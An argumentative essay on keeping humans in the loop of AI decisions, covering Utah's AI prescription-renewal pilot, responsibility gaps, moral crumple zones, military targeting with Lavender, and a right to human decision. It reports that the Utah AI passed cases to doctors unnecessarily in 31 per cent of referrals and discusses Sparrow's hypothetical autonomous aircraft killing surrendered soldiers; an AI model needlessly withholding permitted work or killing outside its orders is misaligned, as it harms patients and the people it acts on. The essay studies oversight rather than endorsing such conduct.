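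The claim that this reason favours "whatever process decides best" is more doubtful, because "best" could mean most accurate or best all things considered. In Chomanski's example, Queen Oona's greater accuracy seems welcome even when nobody can explain it, which supports reading "best" as "most accurate". Danaher would reject that reading for public decisions, because he thinks people must also be able to understand those decisions.

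Vincent's question about the child shows that the answer depends heavily on the kind of decision. A parent who wants the surgeon to take the pill wants the child to survive, and would presumably choose a robot surgeon if it had a better record. But if the child were a defendant, the parent might well prefer a lenient judge to an accurate one. Patients and doctors mostly want the same result, so accuracy serves the patient. A bail decision also affects possible victims, and people disagree about how to weigh the victims' safety against the defendant's freedom.

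If "best" means most accurate, the argument leaves out some of what we owe a defendant. If it means best all things considered, evidence about accuracy is not enough to show that a process is better without a human. The argument can seem stronger than it is if "best" changes meaning between its second and third steps.

The evidence on accuracy is mixed. Doctors who used AI often scored no higher than the AI alone, but the judge in the Wisconsin bail trial was more accurate than the risk score. Froomkin and colleagues' worry also shows that which option is more accurate may depend on the period we measure. A process without doctors could be more accurate this year but less accurate in 15 years, if nobody is left who can find its mistakes.

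Even if every step holds, the argument is a reason to stop requiring a person's approval for each decision, but not to dismiss the people who audit the system, take over unusual cases or talk to patients, as long as they improve the results. It may even be a reason to enhance them. The argument is not biased against people, since if a drug made doctors more accurate than the model, the same concern for patients would be a reason to switch the model off.

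### The reversal test

People who accept parts of this argument may still feel that removing the doctor goes too far. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) offers a way to examine that feeling by considering a safe and affordable way of raising human intelligence. Someone who thinks more intelligence would be bad usually doesn't think less would be good. If so, she must believe the present level is close to ideal. Since only a few of the many possible levels could be ideal, Bostrom and Ord think she owes us a reason for believing that we happen to be at one of them. Without a reason, we may suspect status quo bias, a preference for things as they are simply because they are that way. Bostrom and Ord accept that people can often give the reason, and they don't claim that "preferring the status quo is always unjustified" (quoted in LessWrong's *reversal test*).

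We can apply the test to the share of decisions that a person must approve. American law normally requires a doctor or another licensed prescriber to authorise every prescription renewal. If someone thinks it would be worse to require this for only half of renewals, but that requiring two doctors for each one would waste their time, she has to explain why one signature is the right number. The rule dates from a time when the alternative to a doctor was usually a person with less training, so it would be a coincidence if it were still ideal now that software can ask the patient a doctor's questions.

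Danaher explains on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2012), that Bostrom and Ord propose two tests. In the other one, people consider whether they would undo a change after the emergency that prompted it had ended. If a rural clinic lost its doctors and let an AI system renew prescriptions for two years, and patients did as well as before, should newly hired doctors go back to signing every renewal? Someone who sees no point in this will find it hard to explain why other clinics should keep the signatures now.

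The test works less well for "human involvement" because that isn't a single quantity. A clinic could have its doctors review fewer renewals but spend longer on each, which is less involvement in one sense and more in another. The test also doesn't support full automation, whose supporters need a separate reason for thinking that no review is better than a little.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

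Utah is testing several levels of human involvement in prescription renewals. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), a 12-month contract it signed with a New York start-up in October 2025. Doctronic's AI system checks a patient's identity, reads a photograph of the pill bottle or label and looks up the prescription in an electronic network. It asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent tests, then approves a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. The 192 permitted drugs include vitamins, but also antidepressants and blood thinners.

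The contract reduces the doctor's role in stages:

| Patients | What a doctor reviews |
|---|---|
| First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| All later patients | 5 to 10 per cent of renewals, each month |

A human is in the loop only for the first 250 patients. After that, the renewal goes ahead if the doctor does nothing.

Seven months into Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals, a doctor still had to approve each renewal, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told the magazine that there were still "doctors in the loop, but the AI is still doing all the work", which fairly describes doctors approving decisions rather than making them. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* was therefore premature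 in January 2026 when it described the AI as renewing prescriptions "without physician involvement".

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the contract only after the system was live, and in April it asked the state to suspend the programme. It argued that every refill requires a doctor to reassess the patient, and that without reassessment patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce argued in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that the pilot was already safe because a licensed doctor reviewed every decision. This argument defends only the first stage, and the contract is meant to test whether the state can do without that review.

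The reversal test also challenges the board's position. Doctronic claims in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. The company has an interest in saying so, but if it is right, ordinary practice already falls short of the reassessment the board describes. The board could pass the test by asking for more clinician involvement than patients get now, but it would find it harder to defend a quick signature as the right amount.

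In May, the state published results from the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and passed the other 28 per cent to a doctor. When it recommended renewal, the reviewing doctor agreed 91 per cent of the time and otherwise wanted more information. A second doctor then reviewed the disputed cases, and in 97 per cent of cases at least one doctor thought the renewal appropriate. When the AI passed a case on, doctors thought it had been too cautious 31 per cent of the time.

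In every 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend about 720 renewals. The first doctor would want more information about 65 of these, and neither doctor would be satisfied with about 22. If doctors reviewed only 5 to 10 per cent of renewals, they would see one or two of those 22, and roughly 20 would pass without review. The 22 are not proven errors, and the state's analysis generally rated the disagreements as mild risks.

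Agreement is also weak evidence of accuracy, because the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors and judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. Daniel Aaron, a doctor and legal scholar at the University of Utah, said in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that when a patient mentions a headache or a rash at a renewal, a clinician works out whether the drug is responsible. A reviewer can't do this if the AI never asked about the symptom. The second doctor also looked only at cases where the first had not accepted the AI's recommendation, so the 97 per cent figure leaves out any disagreements that a second review of the accepted cases might have found.

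*Healthcare AI*, a set of slides from the State of Utah, makes a fairer comparison, reporting that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This suggests that the AI's recommendations resemble a doctor's, but it does not show that patients are better off. When the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on the pilot after about three months, the pilot had produced no robust evidence of benefit. The office had begun to receive favourable anecdotes, such as patients getting help in several languages and at any hour, and had heard of no serious safety incidents. This evidence gives little support yet to the claim that renewals go better without a doctor, and none to the claim by Doctronic's other founder, Adam Oskowitz, that the AI is "infinitely safer than a human doctor".

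### What could justify the present amount

Someone who defends requiring the doctor's signature can answer the reversal test by pointing out that changing a system costs money and that people make mistakes while they learn the new one. If renewals by AI would be only slightly better, the change might not be worth it. But these problems are temporary, so they are a better reason for waiting than for never changing.

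Irreversible changes need more caution. If Doctronic's system turned out to be dangerous, Utah's doctors could go back to signing renewals within days, because they still prescribe the same drugs to other patients. But if medical students avoided radiology for 15 years and the diagnostic models then failed, training new radiologists would take about a decade.

A change can also become hard to reverse because institutions build on it. Health law scholar Michelle Mello, quoted in TechTarget, warns of "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes a system after it is adopted without facing the same scrutiny again. Oskowitz has said that Doctronic can tune its AI to approve more renewals in response to cases where it was too cautious. If it does, the five-month results would come from a more cautious system than the one in use.

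Utah already allows AI to write new prescriptions as well as renew old ones. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that in October Nolla Health began offering AI-written prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels. A doctor reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance, and the next 400 patients' afterwards. Nolla met with the licensing board before the state approved the pilot, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. Acne creams carry little risk, so they are a sensible place to start. But a good record of renewing drugs that a doctor chose is poor evidence that an AI system can choose drugs itself.

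Unknown failures are another good reason to keep people involved at first. If all 250 patients in Doctronic's first stage avoid serious harm, the upper limit on the rate of harm, at 95 per cent confidence, is still about 1.2 per cent, using the standard rule of thumb of three divided by the number of patients. That rate would be far too high for routine renewals. If the next 1,000 patients also avoid serious harm, the limit falls to about 0.24 per cent. A software fault can also affect every patient who takes a particular drug, whereas one doctor's bad habit affects only her own patients.

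This supports reducing review in stages, as Utah plans to, but it becomes a weaker reason for keeping the doctor as evidence grows, provided someone is looking for harm. A patient who slowly becomes ill on an outdated dose may never appear in a report of serious incidents, so following patients' health for a year or two would be more informative than counting how often doctors agree with the AI.

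Values other than accuracy don't weaken in this way, but they matter more in some decisions than in others. Patients in Utah choose to use the AI and can ask for a human doctor at any point. One who only wants her blood pressure tablets on time may not care who approved them. A defendant awaiting a bail decision has chosen neither the court nor its software. If the state owes him a hearing before a judge, a more accurate risk score would not by itself justify removing the judge.

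## Who is responsible when a human approves an AI's decision

Suppose Ruth signs off on a model's finding that a scan shows no bleed, and the patient dies that night from a bleed the model missed. Ruth was kept in the loop partly so that somebody would answer for a serious decision. But people normally blame someone only for what she could have known and prevented. If Ruth had no realistic chance of catching the mistake, her signature doesn't make it fair to blame her.

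### The responsibility gap

The argument that a machine can do harm for which nobody is to blame is usually traced to Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. It has four steps:

1. We can fairly hold a person responsible for something only if she had enough control over it, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives.
2. A machine that learns while in use changes the rules it acts on, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control everything it does.
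3. Therefore some of the harm these machines do is harm for which we can fairly hold nobody responsible.
4. Society won't give the machines up, because simpler ones can't do the same work.

Matthias argues that an ordinary machine's operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by describing what the machine will do. Someone who burns her house down with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. No manual can describe what a learning machine will do after it has learned. In one of his examples, a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system learns by trial and error and has to make some errors.

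The second step is strongest for systems that keep learning while people use them. If a hospital freezes a diagnostic model after testing it, it still can't tell in advance which scans the model will misread, but it can know roughly how many. If it knows that the model misses four bleeds in every 1,000 scans and uses it anyway, the managers can be held responsible for accepting that rate, even if nobody could have foreseen the particular miss. Matthias therefore seems too quick to dismiss such statistics on the grounds that they don't guarantee that a machine will avoid errors.

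*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies a similar argument to war and adds the moral premise that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, because otherwise we treat the enemy "like vermin". Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would take too many resources.

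The programmers are not to blame if they warned the army that this could happen, or if the aircraft acted on experience they could not foresee. Sparrow compares them to the parents of children who have left home. The commander who sent the aircraft took a risk, as an artillery officer does when a shell might land off target. But a shell doesn't choose its target, and the more the machine decides for itself, the less fair it is to blame the commander. We cannot blame the machine either, since blame implies the possibility of punishment, and Sparrow doubts that a machine could suffer in the way that meaningful punishment requires. He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

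The blog Practical Ethics replies that people who knowingly deploy a weapon that will commit war crimes are responsible for those crimes, so there is no responsibility gap. A gap is most plausible when they don't know, but even then we can ask whether they should have found out.

Sparrow's own comparison with child soldiers also seems to count against him. He argues that children are independent enough that their commander doesn't fully control them, but not mature enough to be responsible for what they do. Most people would still blame the commander for any killings the children commit, because he gave them weapons knowing he could not fully control them. The same could be true of a commander who deploys an unpredictable machine.

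The size of the gap depends partly on what "responsible" means. For Matthias, it can mean that a person should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked, or that she is a fair target of reactions such as resentment and praise. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon argue that much of the dispute repeats an older one about how important these reactions are to responsibility. After the missed bleed, the family may have no one they can fairly resent, but they can still demand an explanation from the manager who bought the model.

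### Whether a signature closes the gap

The obvious way to close the gap is to have a person approve each decision. Matthias considers this for a system that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images and calls it the "trivial solution". He objects that the system was meant for places without an experienced pathologist, so it would be unnecessary if an expert were available to check every result. That objection no longer applies generally, because hospitals with plenty of doctors also use diagnostic models. His other objection, which holds up better, is that a person can't supervise a machine that has information she lacks or that handles too many variables too quickly for her to follow.

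Sparrow accepts that requiring human approval would avoid his dilemma for a while, but he expects armies to drop the requirement. Combat is getting faster, an enemy can jam the link between a weapon and its operator, and an army that waits for approval may lose to one that doesn't.

He also thinks a version of the problem remains even when people have the last word. In his example, a computer uses data from radar and other sensors to show a fighter pilot moving icons, each marked as friend or foe. The pilot decides to fire, but his only reason for believing the other aircraft is hostile is the icon. If the icon is wrong, someone still has to answer for the mistake that led to his decision. Ruth is better placed than the pilot because she can look at the scan herself. If she has no time to look, her position is much like his.

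Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose instead that a person of sufficiently high standing volunteer to take responsibility for what autonomous military robots do. They call this "blank check" responsibility. Victims' relatives would then have someone to confront, and a general who knew she would lose her post if the robots did wrong might test them more carefully. But a promise can create a duty to explain, resign or pay compensation more easily than it can create guilt. If a robot did something that the general had taken every reasonable step to prevent, having signed a document beforehand would not make her guilty of murder.

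A reviewer who has to approve decisions faster than she can check them also, in effect, accepts responsibility for whatever the AI decides. The difference is that she usually has low standing and may not realise she has accepted it.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people who work with automated systems often take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. Elish compares them to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account, blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and draws attention away from the people who designed and managed it.

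One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. The flight computers on an Airbus normally overrule any pilot action that would take the aircraft outside safe limits. During the flight, ice crystals blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot could not work without them, so control passed to the pilots, without the usual protection against a stall.

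An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. Pilots recover by lowering the nose, but one of the pilots raised it. A stall begins at about 10 degrees. The angle should have been about 3, but it eventually reached 41. The computer treated such an extreme figure as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the figure became valid again and the stall warning returned, so the correct action set off the alarm. Neither of the two pilots at the controls could feel what the other was doing, and at one point one was pushing forward while the other pulled back. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

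The French investigators blamed a combination of things, including the crew's responses, their training and the way the aircraft presented information. American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already knew that this type of sensor could ice up and had begun to replace it, but not yet on this aircraft. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus aircraft, where pilots monitor more than they fly. American rules nevertheless make the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the operation of the aircraft, however much of it a computer does. Regulators also count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Elish points out that when a handover goes wrong, this leaves the pilot as the only part of the system that can have failed.

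The pilots made a terrible mistake while they still had enough height to recover. Elish accepts that they had enough information to react, and that automation has made flying much safer overall. Her case therefore supports dividing the blame more than clearing the pilots. The manufacturer, the airline and the regulators helped create a job in which people did very little for hours and then suddenly had to do something difficult.

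The same is true of a test driver for Uber whose self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault but that the driver might face charges. Prosecutors later declined to charge the company, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Police believed she had been streaming a television programme, so she was not blameless. But Uber had given her the job of watching a car that rarely needed her to intervene, and decades of research had shown that people do such jobs badly.

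Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a software fault caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give several patients massive overdoses. The technicians could not tell that the machine had malfunctioned, and the press blamed the computer. Investigators had already spent months finding the cause by the time the story became public. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form soon after a highly publicised accident, and in her main cases the operator also seemed to have had a chance to step in. If a doctor must approve every diagnosis, she will always seem to have had that chance, because her approval will be on file.

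Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility for preventing harm without the ability to prevent it. The fair response is to give these people more control or less of the blame.

### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offers one way to tell whether she has enough control. Campaigners and governments had begun to demand "meaningful human control" over weapons, but nobody had explained in detail what it required. Having a human in the loop was clearly not enough, because a person who only pressed a button whenever a light came on would count as being in the loop.

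Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory of responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this theory, I am responsible for an action if the process that led to it was my own and would have responded to strong reasons to act differently. Someone whose phobia stops her from going outside to rescue a person fails this test, because she sees the reason to help but can't act on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory to decisions people make with machines and arrive at two necessary conditions.

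The first is *tracking*, which requires the whole system, including its human operators, to respond to the moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts those reasons depend on. If those facts were different in an important way, the system would have to behave differently.

A system can give correct answers by relying on the wrong feature. One program distinguished wolves from huskies in photographs by detecting snow, because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A diagnostic model could similarly learn to associate bleeds with the portable scanner a hospital uses for its sickest patients. It might score well in tests at that hospital and then miss a bleed in someone who walked in and was scanned on the ordinary machine.

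The second condition, *tracing*, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her to account for its effects. If the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, and the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon, nobody meets the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven regard this as a responsibility gap even though everyone meant well.

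Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision. People who design a system well and use it only where it works could keep it under meaningful control without watching every step. For example, a self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists might remain under control if the city gave it separate lanes. Meaningful control also doesn't make a decision good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an illegal attack is guilty because he has the weapon under control.

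### A reviewer with ten seconds

Suppose the hospital gives Ruth ten seconds to approve or reject each of the model's diagnoses. In that time she might notice that a scan belongs to a child when the model was tested on adults. She can't open the patient's drug list or compare neighbouring images, so she would approve the same diagnosis whether or not the patient was taking blood thinners. If the model doesn't take blood thinners into account either, the system fails to track a fact that matters. If the model does respond to everything relevant, the system may meet the condition, but it would do so just as well without her.

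The tracing condition also points away from Ruth. She knows people will blame her if a patient dies, but she may know little about when the model fails. The manager who set the pace could find out the model's error rate and how many errors doctors catch in ten seconds. If he does, and accepts that he will have to answer for the result, the condition is met. It is not met if he assumes Ruth will catch the model's errors while she assumes he has had it properly tested.

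That doesn't excuse Ruth from everything. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that people who work with such systems have a duty to check beforehand whether the system will let them do what they ought to do. In their example, equipment that a pilot should have inspected locks him into a situation that leads to an accident. He is responsible for the accident because he skipped the inspection, unless the designers or mechanics he reasonably relied on had failed in their own duties.

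Ruth should therefore tell the hospital that ten seconds is too short, either before she starts or as soon as she finds out. If she does and the manager refuses to change it, he is mostly responsible for what she then misses. Hospitals would find this easier to apply if they recorded such warnings, because otherwise the only document left after a death may be the one Ruth signed.

The manager can't work out from the two conditions how many seconds would be enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open how responsive a system has to be, and to whose reasons, because they think this varies with the setting. The hospital could get a better idea by planting errors and measuring how many of them doctors catch in ten seconds, a minute and five minutes.

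### Whether some gaps are welcome

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap, which everyone discussed so far has treated as a problem to solve. Some moral choices are tragic, and being responsible for them is a burden. Danaher says people cope by convincing themselves that the choice wasn't tragic, handing it to somebody else, or making it and living with the psychological consequences. Handing it to a machine could be a less burdensome form of delegation, but only if we accept that nobody bears the full responsibility afterwards.

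Suppose Ruth has one intensive care bed left and two patients with equally strong claims to it. If she chooses between them, she may spend the rest of her life thinking about the one she turned away. If she asks a colleague to choose, the colleague bears that burden instead. If software chooses, perhaps nobody has to bear it.

This is a humane argument, and blame does do harm. But someone has to tell the software how to rank patients, and that person makes the tragic choice in advance for everyone who will need a bed. The family of a patient who didn't get a bed would still want to know why. If the choice became painless for the hospital, its managers might also feel less pressure to pay for another bed.

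Danaher could reply that the hospital can explain the ranking, and compensate people for mistakes in applying it, without anyone feeling guilty. A reviewer for the online law journal Jotwell, who had previously argued for closing accountability gaps, observes that Danaher is more concerned with moral responsibility than with legal liability. Matthias notes that societies already use insurance and taxes to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. Danaher's argument is therefore most persuasive when there is no right answer and the institution still has to explain itself and pay. It does little to excuse a missed bleed, since the scan had a correct reading and a better process might have found it.

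### Enhanced people and blame

If responsibility requires control, someone with more control should have fewer excuses. A doctor who misses a bleed in the tenth hour of her shift can say that she was exhausted. If she had taken a drug that kept her fully alert, she would not have that excuse, and we might blame her more for the same mistake.

But greater ability in one respect increases responsibility only for errors it could have prevented. Being alert doesn't help a doctor know that the manufacturer tested the model only on adults. It would also be perverse to punish Ruth, who took the drug to protect her patients, more harshly than colleagues who refused it and missed more bleeds. We can avoid this by judging her overall conduct separately from how much we blame her for one mistake. Her alertness may make a particular lapse less excusable, but her decision to take the drug still counts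 in her favour.

In Fischer and Ravizza's theory, a potent drug can also remove responsibility if the person was not at fault for being under its influence. This excuses a driver whose tea somebody secretly drugged, but not a drunk driver, whose responsibility traces back to his decision to drink. An employee who takes a stimulant because her employer recommends it is somewhere between the two, because she knows she is taking it but relies on the employer's assurance that it won't affect her judgement.

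In April 2002, two American fighter pilots, Harry Schmidt and William Umbach, were flying back from a long patrol in Afghanistan when they saw gunfire on the ground near Kandahar. It came from Canadian soldiers holding a night training exercise at Tarnak Farm. Nobody had told the pilots about the exercise. Schmidt asked permission to fire, and the controllers told him to hold. He said he was acting in self-defence and dropped a laser-guided bomb, which killed four of the Canadians and injured eight.

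Both pilots had taken dextroamphetamine, which the US Air Force issued as "go pills" to keep pilots awake. Their lawyers argued that the drug might have impaired the pilots' judgement, and that taking it was hardly voluntary because a commander could ground a pilot who declined it. The air force defended the pills as a safe and long-established protection against fatigue.

The joint American and Canadian investigators found that the pilots had caused the deaths by failing to exercise proper flight discipline, and that failings in their chain of command had contributed. They did not name the drug as the cause. The military later dropped manslaughter charges. In 2004 an air force general found Schmidt guilty of dereliction of duty, reprimanded him and fined him about $5,700. Umbach was reprimanded and retired.

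The finding doesn't prove that the pills had no effect, since nobody could observe how Schmidt would have acted without them. If they had made him too impulsive to obey an instruction to hold fire, much of the responsibility would lie with the commanders and doctors who issued them and were supposed to understand their effects. If they only kept him awake, he couldn't use fatigue as an excuse. Either way, the air force had still failed to tell the pilots about the exercise, and better concentration could not have told them about it.

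People who take an AI's advice may be tempted to make a similar excuse. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of someone who decides an important matter by tossing a coin. He can't blame the coin, because he chose to rely on it and knew what it was. Likewise, a doctor who copies the model's answers to finish early can't blame the model. A doctor whose hospital disciplines staff for disagreeing with the model has a much better excuse, but the hospital is then more to blame.

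### Twenty seconds per target

All of these problems arise together in military targeting, where an error can kill a family and the people who know what happened usually can't discuss it. In April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call reported, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said the army approved widespread use of Lavender's lists after checking a sample and finding that the system was right about 90 per cent of the time. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

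The army rejected this account and said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its analysts must examine each target independently and establish that an attack would comply with international law and the army's own rules. The records that could show how long analysts spent and what they looked at are not public.

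If the officers' account is accurate, the review did almost nothing to track the most important reason, whether the target was a combatant. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 people marked were not militants. An officer who checked every target's sex without error would remove any women among those 100 but still approve all the men.

This would still not be a responsibility gap, because on this account senior officers knew roughly how often the system was wrong, decided that the rate was acceptable and set the standard of review. They would be far more responsible for the deaths than the programmers Sparrow worries about, who could not foresee what their machine would do. The officer with 20 seconds would share the responsibility, because he knew how little he was checking. He would also be the easiest person to blame if one of the strikes became a scandal.

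If the army's account is accurate, the analysts may well have had meaningful control. That would depend on whether they could see the original intelligence, had time to assess it and sometimes rejected a target as a result.

### Rules and disputes over autonomous weapons

American policy does not require a person to approve each target. Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense last reissued in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation. The directive allows weapons that select and attack targets without further human input, though senior officials must approve many of these before the department develops them and again before it uses them. On this view, people can exercise judgement when they design a weapon, test it and decide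 where to send it.

The legal scholar Mark Roorda thinks that commanders can keep autonomous weapons under sufficient control by following NATO's existing targeting procedures. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a commander can be in control without being present at the moment of attack, but they doubt that procedures alone will make commanders capable of it. Before using such a weapon, a general would have to judge, among other things, whether it could obey the laws of war in that particular place, whether an enemy could tamper with its software and whether her staff could switch it off in time. A rule can make her responsible for these judgements without giving her the knowledge to make them well. The roboticist Noel Sharkey and the philosopher Peter Asaro have campaigned for stricter limits, and Asaro argues that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens.

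The flexibility of the American rules mattered in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic argued that current AI models are too unreliable to select and attack targets without a human, but accepted that such weapons might eventually be important for national defence. The Pentagon said that it did not intend to use Claude in these ways, but that a private company should not decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool.

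In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a risk to its supply chain. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

The Pentagon has a reasonable point about who should make military policy, since voters can remove a government but not a company's managers. However, its assurance depends on what the law forbids, and Directive 3000.09 does not forbid fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's objection is narrower than Sparrow's because it would no longer apply if the models became reliable enough, whereas Sparrow would still ask who was responsible for the deaths.

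Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven record that by November 2015 nine states had called for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons, and Denmark had said that all use of force must remain under meaningful human control. More than 120 states now support negotiating a binding treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants the treaty to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict all others. Russia maintains that existing humanitarian law is sufficient, and the United States has also opposed a new binding treaty.

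The states' group of experts has a mandate to draft the elements of an agreement by the end of 2026, and the convention's members are due to review its work at a conference in November. They decide by consensus, so a single government can block a treaty. Even if they agree on one, much of its effect will depend on how it defines human control. If it only required a person to approve every attack, an officer could comply by spending 20 seconds checking that the target was a man.

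## Whether people have a right to a human decision

Suppose software decides whether a defendant is released before trial, and the most careful judge in the county would have made the same decision. The court has agreed to take responsibility for any mistake. The defendant can't object that the decision was inaccurate or that no one is responsible for it, but he may still think the court owed him a decision made by a person.

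*The right to human decision* lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among those that have endorsed a right to have important AI decisions reviewed by a person with final authority. It is harder to say what this right protects, or how anyone could tell whether it had been respected in a defendant's case.

### Bearing the moral weight

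In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, the philosopher Christine Susienka argues that a person loses something when an AI system decides their case, even if the system always agrees with human experts. She starts from relationships that already carry duties, such as those between doctors and patients, judges and defendants, or fellow citizens. People in these relationships owe one another what the philosopher Stephen Darwall calls recognition respect, which everyone deserves for being a moral agent, however well or badly they have behaved.

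Susienka thinks that when a decision is serious, this respect requires somebody to "bear the moral weight". The judge has to understand what a sentence will mean for this defendant's life, endorse it as her own judgement and take responsibility for it. If the court relies on an AI system's output, nobody bears this weight, because the system can't do any of these things. It has no self-awareness or emotions, and it does not share the vulnerability that lets one person feel compassion for another.

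Unlike a responsibility gap, this loss can occur when nothing has gone wrong. It also differs from Danaher's worry about legitimacy, because a defendant might be able to understand and challenge every factor in his risk score even though no one had considered what jail would do to him.

Susienka adds that a score describes people who resemble the defendant, whereas he deserves what she calls "a judgment about my case". This part of her argument is weaker. She claims that we learn nothing about an individual case from a probability, but a doctor who learns that 60 per cent of similar patients have a bleed has learned something about her own patient. Judges also generalise from earlier defendants, usually without writing down the numbers.

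### The person judged and the person judging

Susienka describes two losses, and they support different conclusions. The defendant does not receive the respect the judge owed him, and the judge loses practice in moral judgement and what the philosopher John Dewey called "effective responsibility", a sense that her contribution shapes the society she lives in.

A judge who sends a mother to jail for a minor theft has to consider whether the law should require it. Susienka cites the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who argues that in a free society every statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether to follow it. A judge who only passes on an AI's recommendation may never consider that question. The same could happen to citizens who let software infer their political preferences and act on them.

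This second loss is a good reason for a society to keep some people making hard decisions, but it doesn't give the defendant a right to a human decision. If a machine would release him today and a judge would need until Monday, he shouldn't have to spend the weekend in jail so that she can exercise her conscience. It would also be strange to tell a patient he must accept a less accurate diagnosis for the sake of his doctor's character. Any such right would have to rest on what the person being judged would lose.

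### The judge who reads out the score

If a judge tells a defendant that she is detaining him because the software recommends it, then on Susienka's account she has reported a decision without making one. A second judge might see the same software score, ask about the defendant's job and learn that his sister could take him in, then detain him anyway but explain why those facts weren't enough. The defendant is detained either way, but only the second judge has considered his case.

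A third judge always follows the score and loses sleep over the people she detains. She bears a weight in the emotional sense, but nothing a defendant tells her could change the result. A fourth is brisk and calm at her fortieth hearing of the day, yet listens and sometimes changes her mind. Susienka thinks that a life-changing decision about someone "ought not leave us cold", but most defendants would surely prefer the fourth judge, because her willingness to decide differently helps them more than the third judge's distress.

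But if willingness to respond is enough, a machine might have it too, since it could record the defendant's statement and revise its recommendation. Susienka would answer that recognition has to come from another moral agent, which is plausible if we consider apologies. If a hospital's software sends a widow a perfectly worded message of apology that no member of staff has read, she hasn't really received an apology.

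The dignity argument is strongest for sentencing and weakest for diagnosis. A criminal sentence tells someone that what he did was wrong, and, as with an apology, it may matter who says so. Reading a head scan is different because whether there is a bleed is a question of fact. Bail falls between the two, because the risk is a prediction but the decision to jail someone who hasn't been convicted is a moral one.

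### The patient who prefers the machine

Suppose a patient knows that the hospital's model reads scans better than Ruth does, and asks for the model's diagnosis without her review. The hospital doesn't seem to degrade him by agreeing. People can usually waive a right that exists for their benefit, and if the hospital overruled him to protect his dignity, it would arguably fail to respect that dignity.

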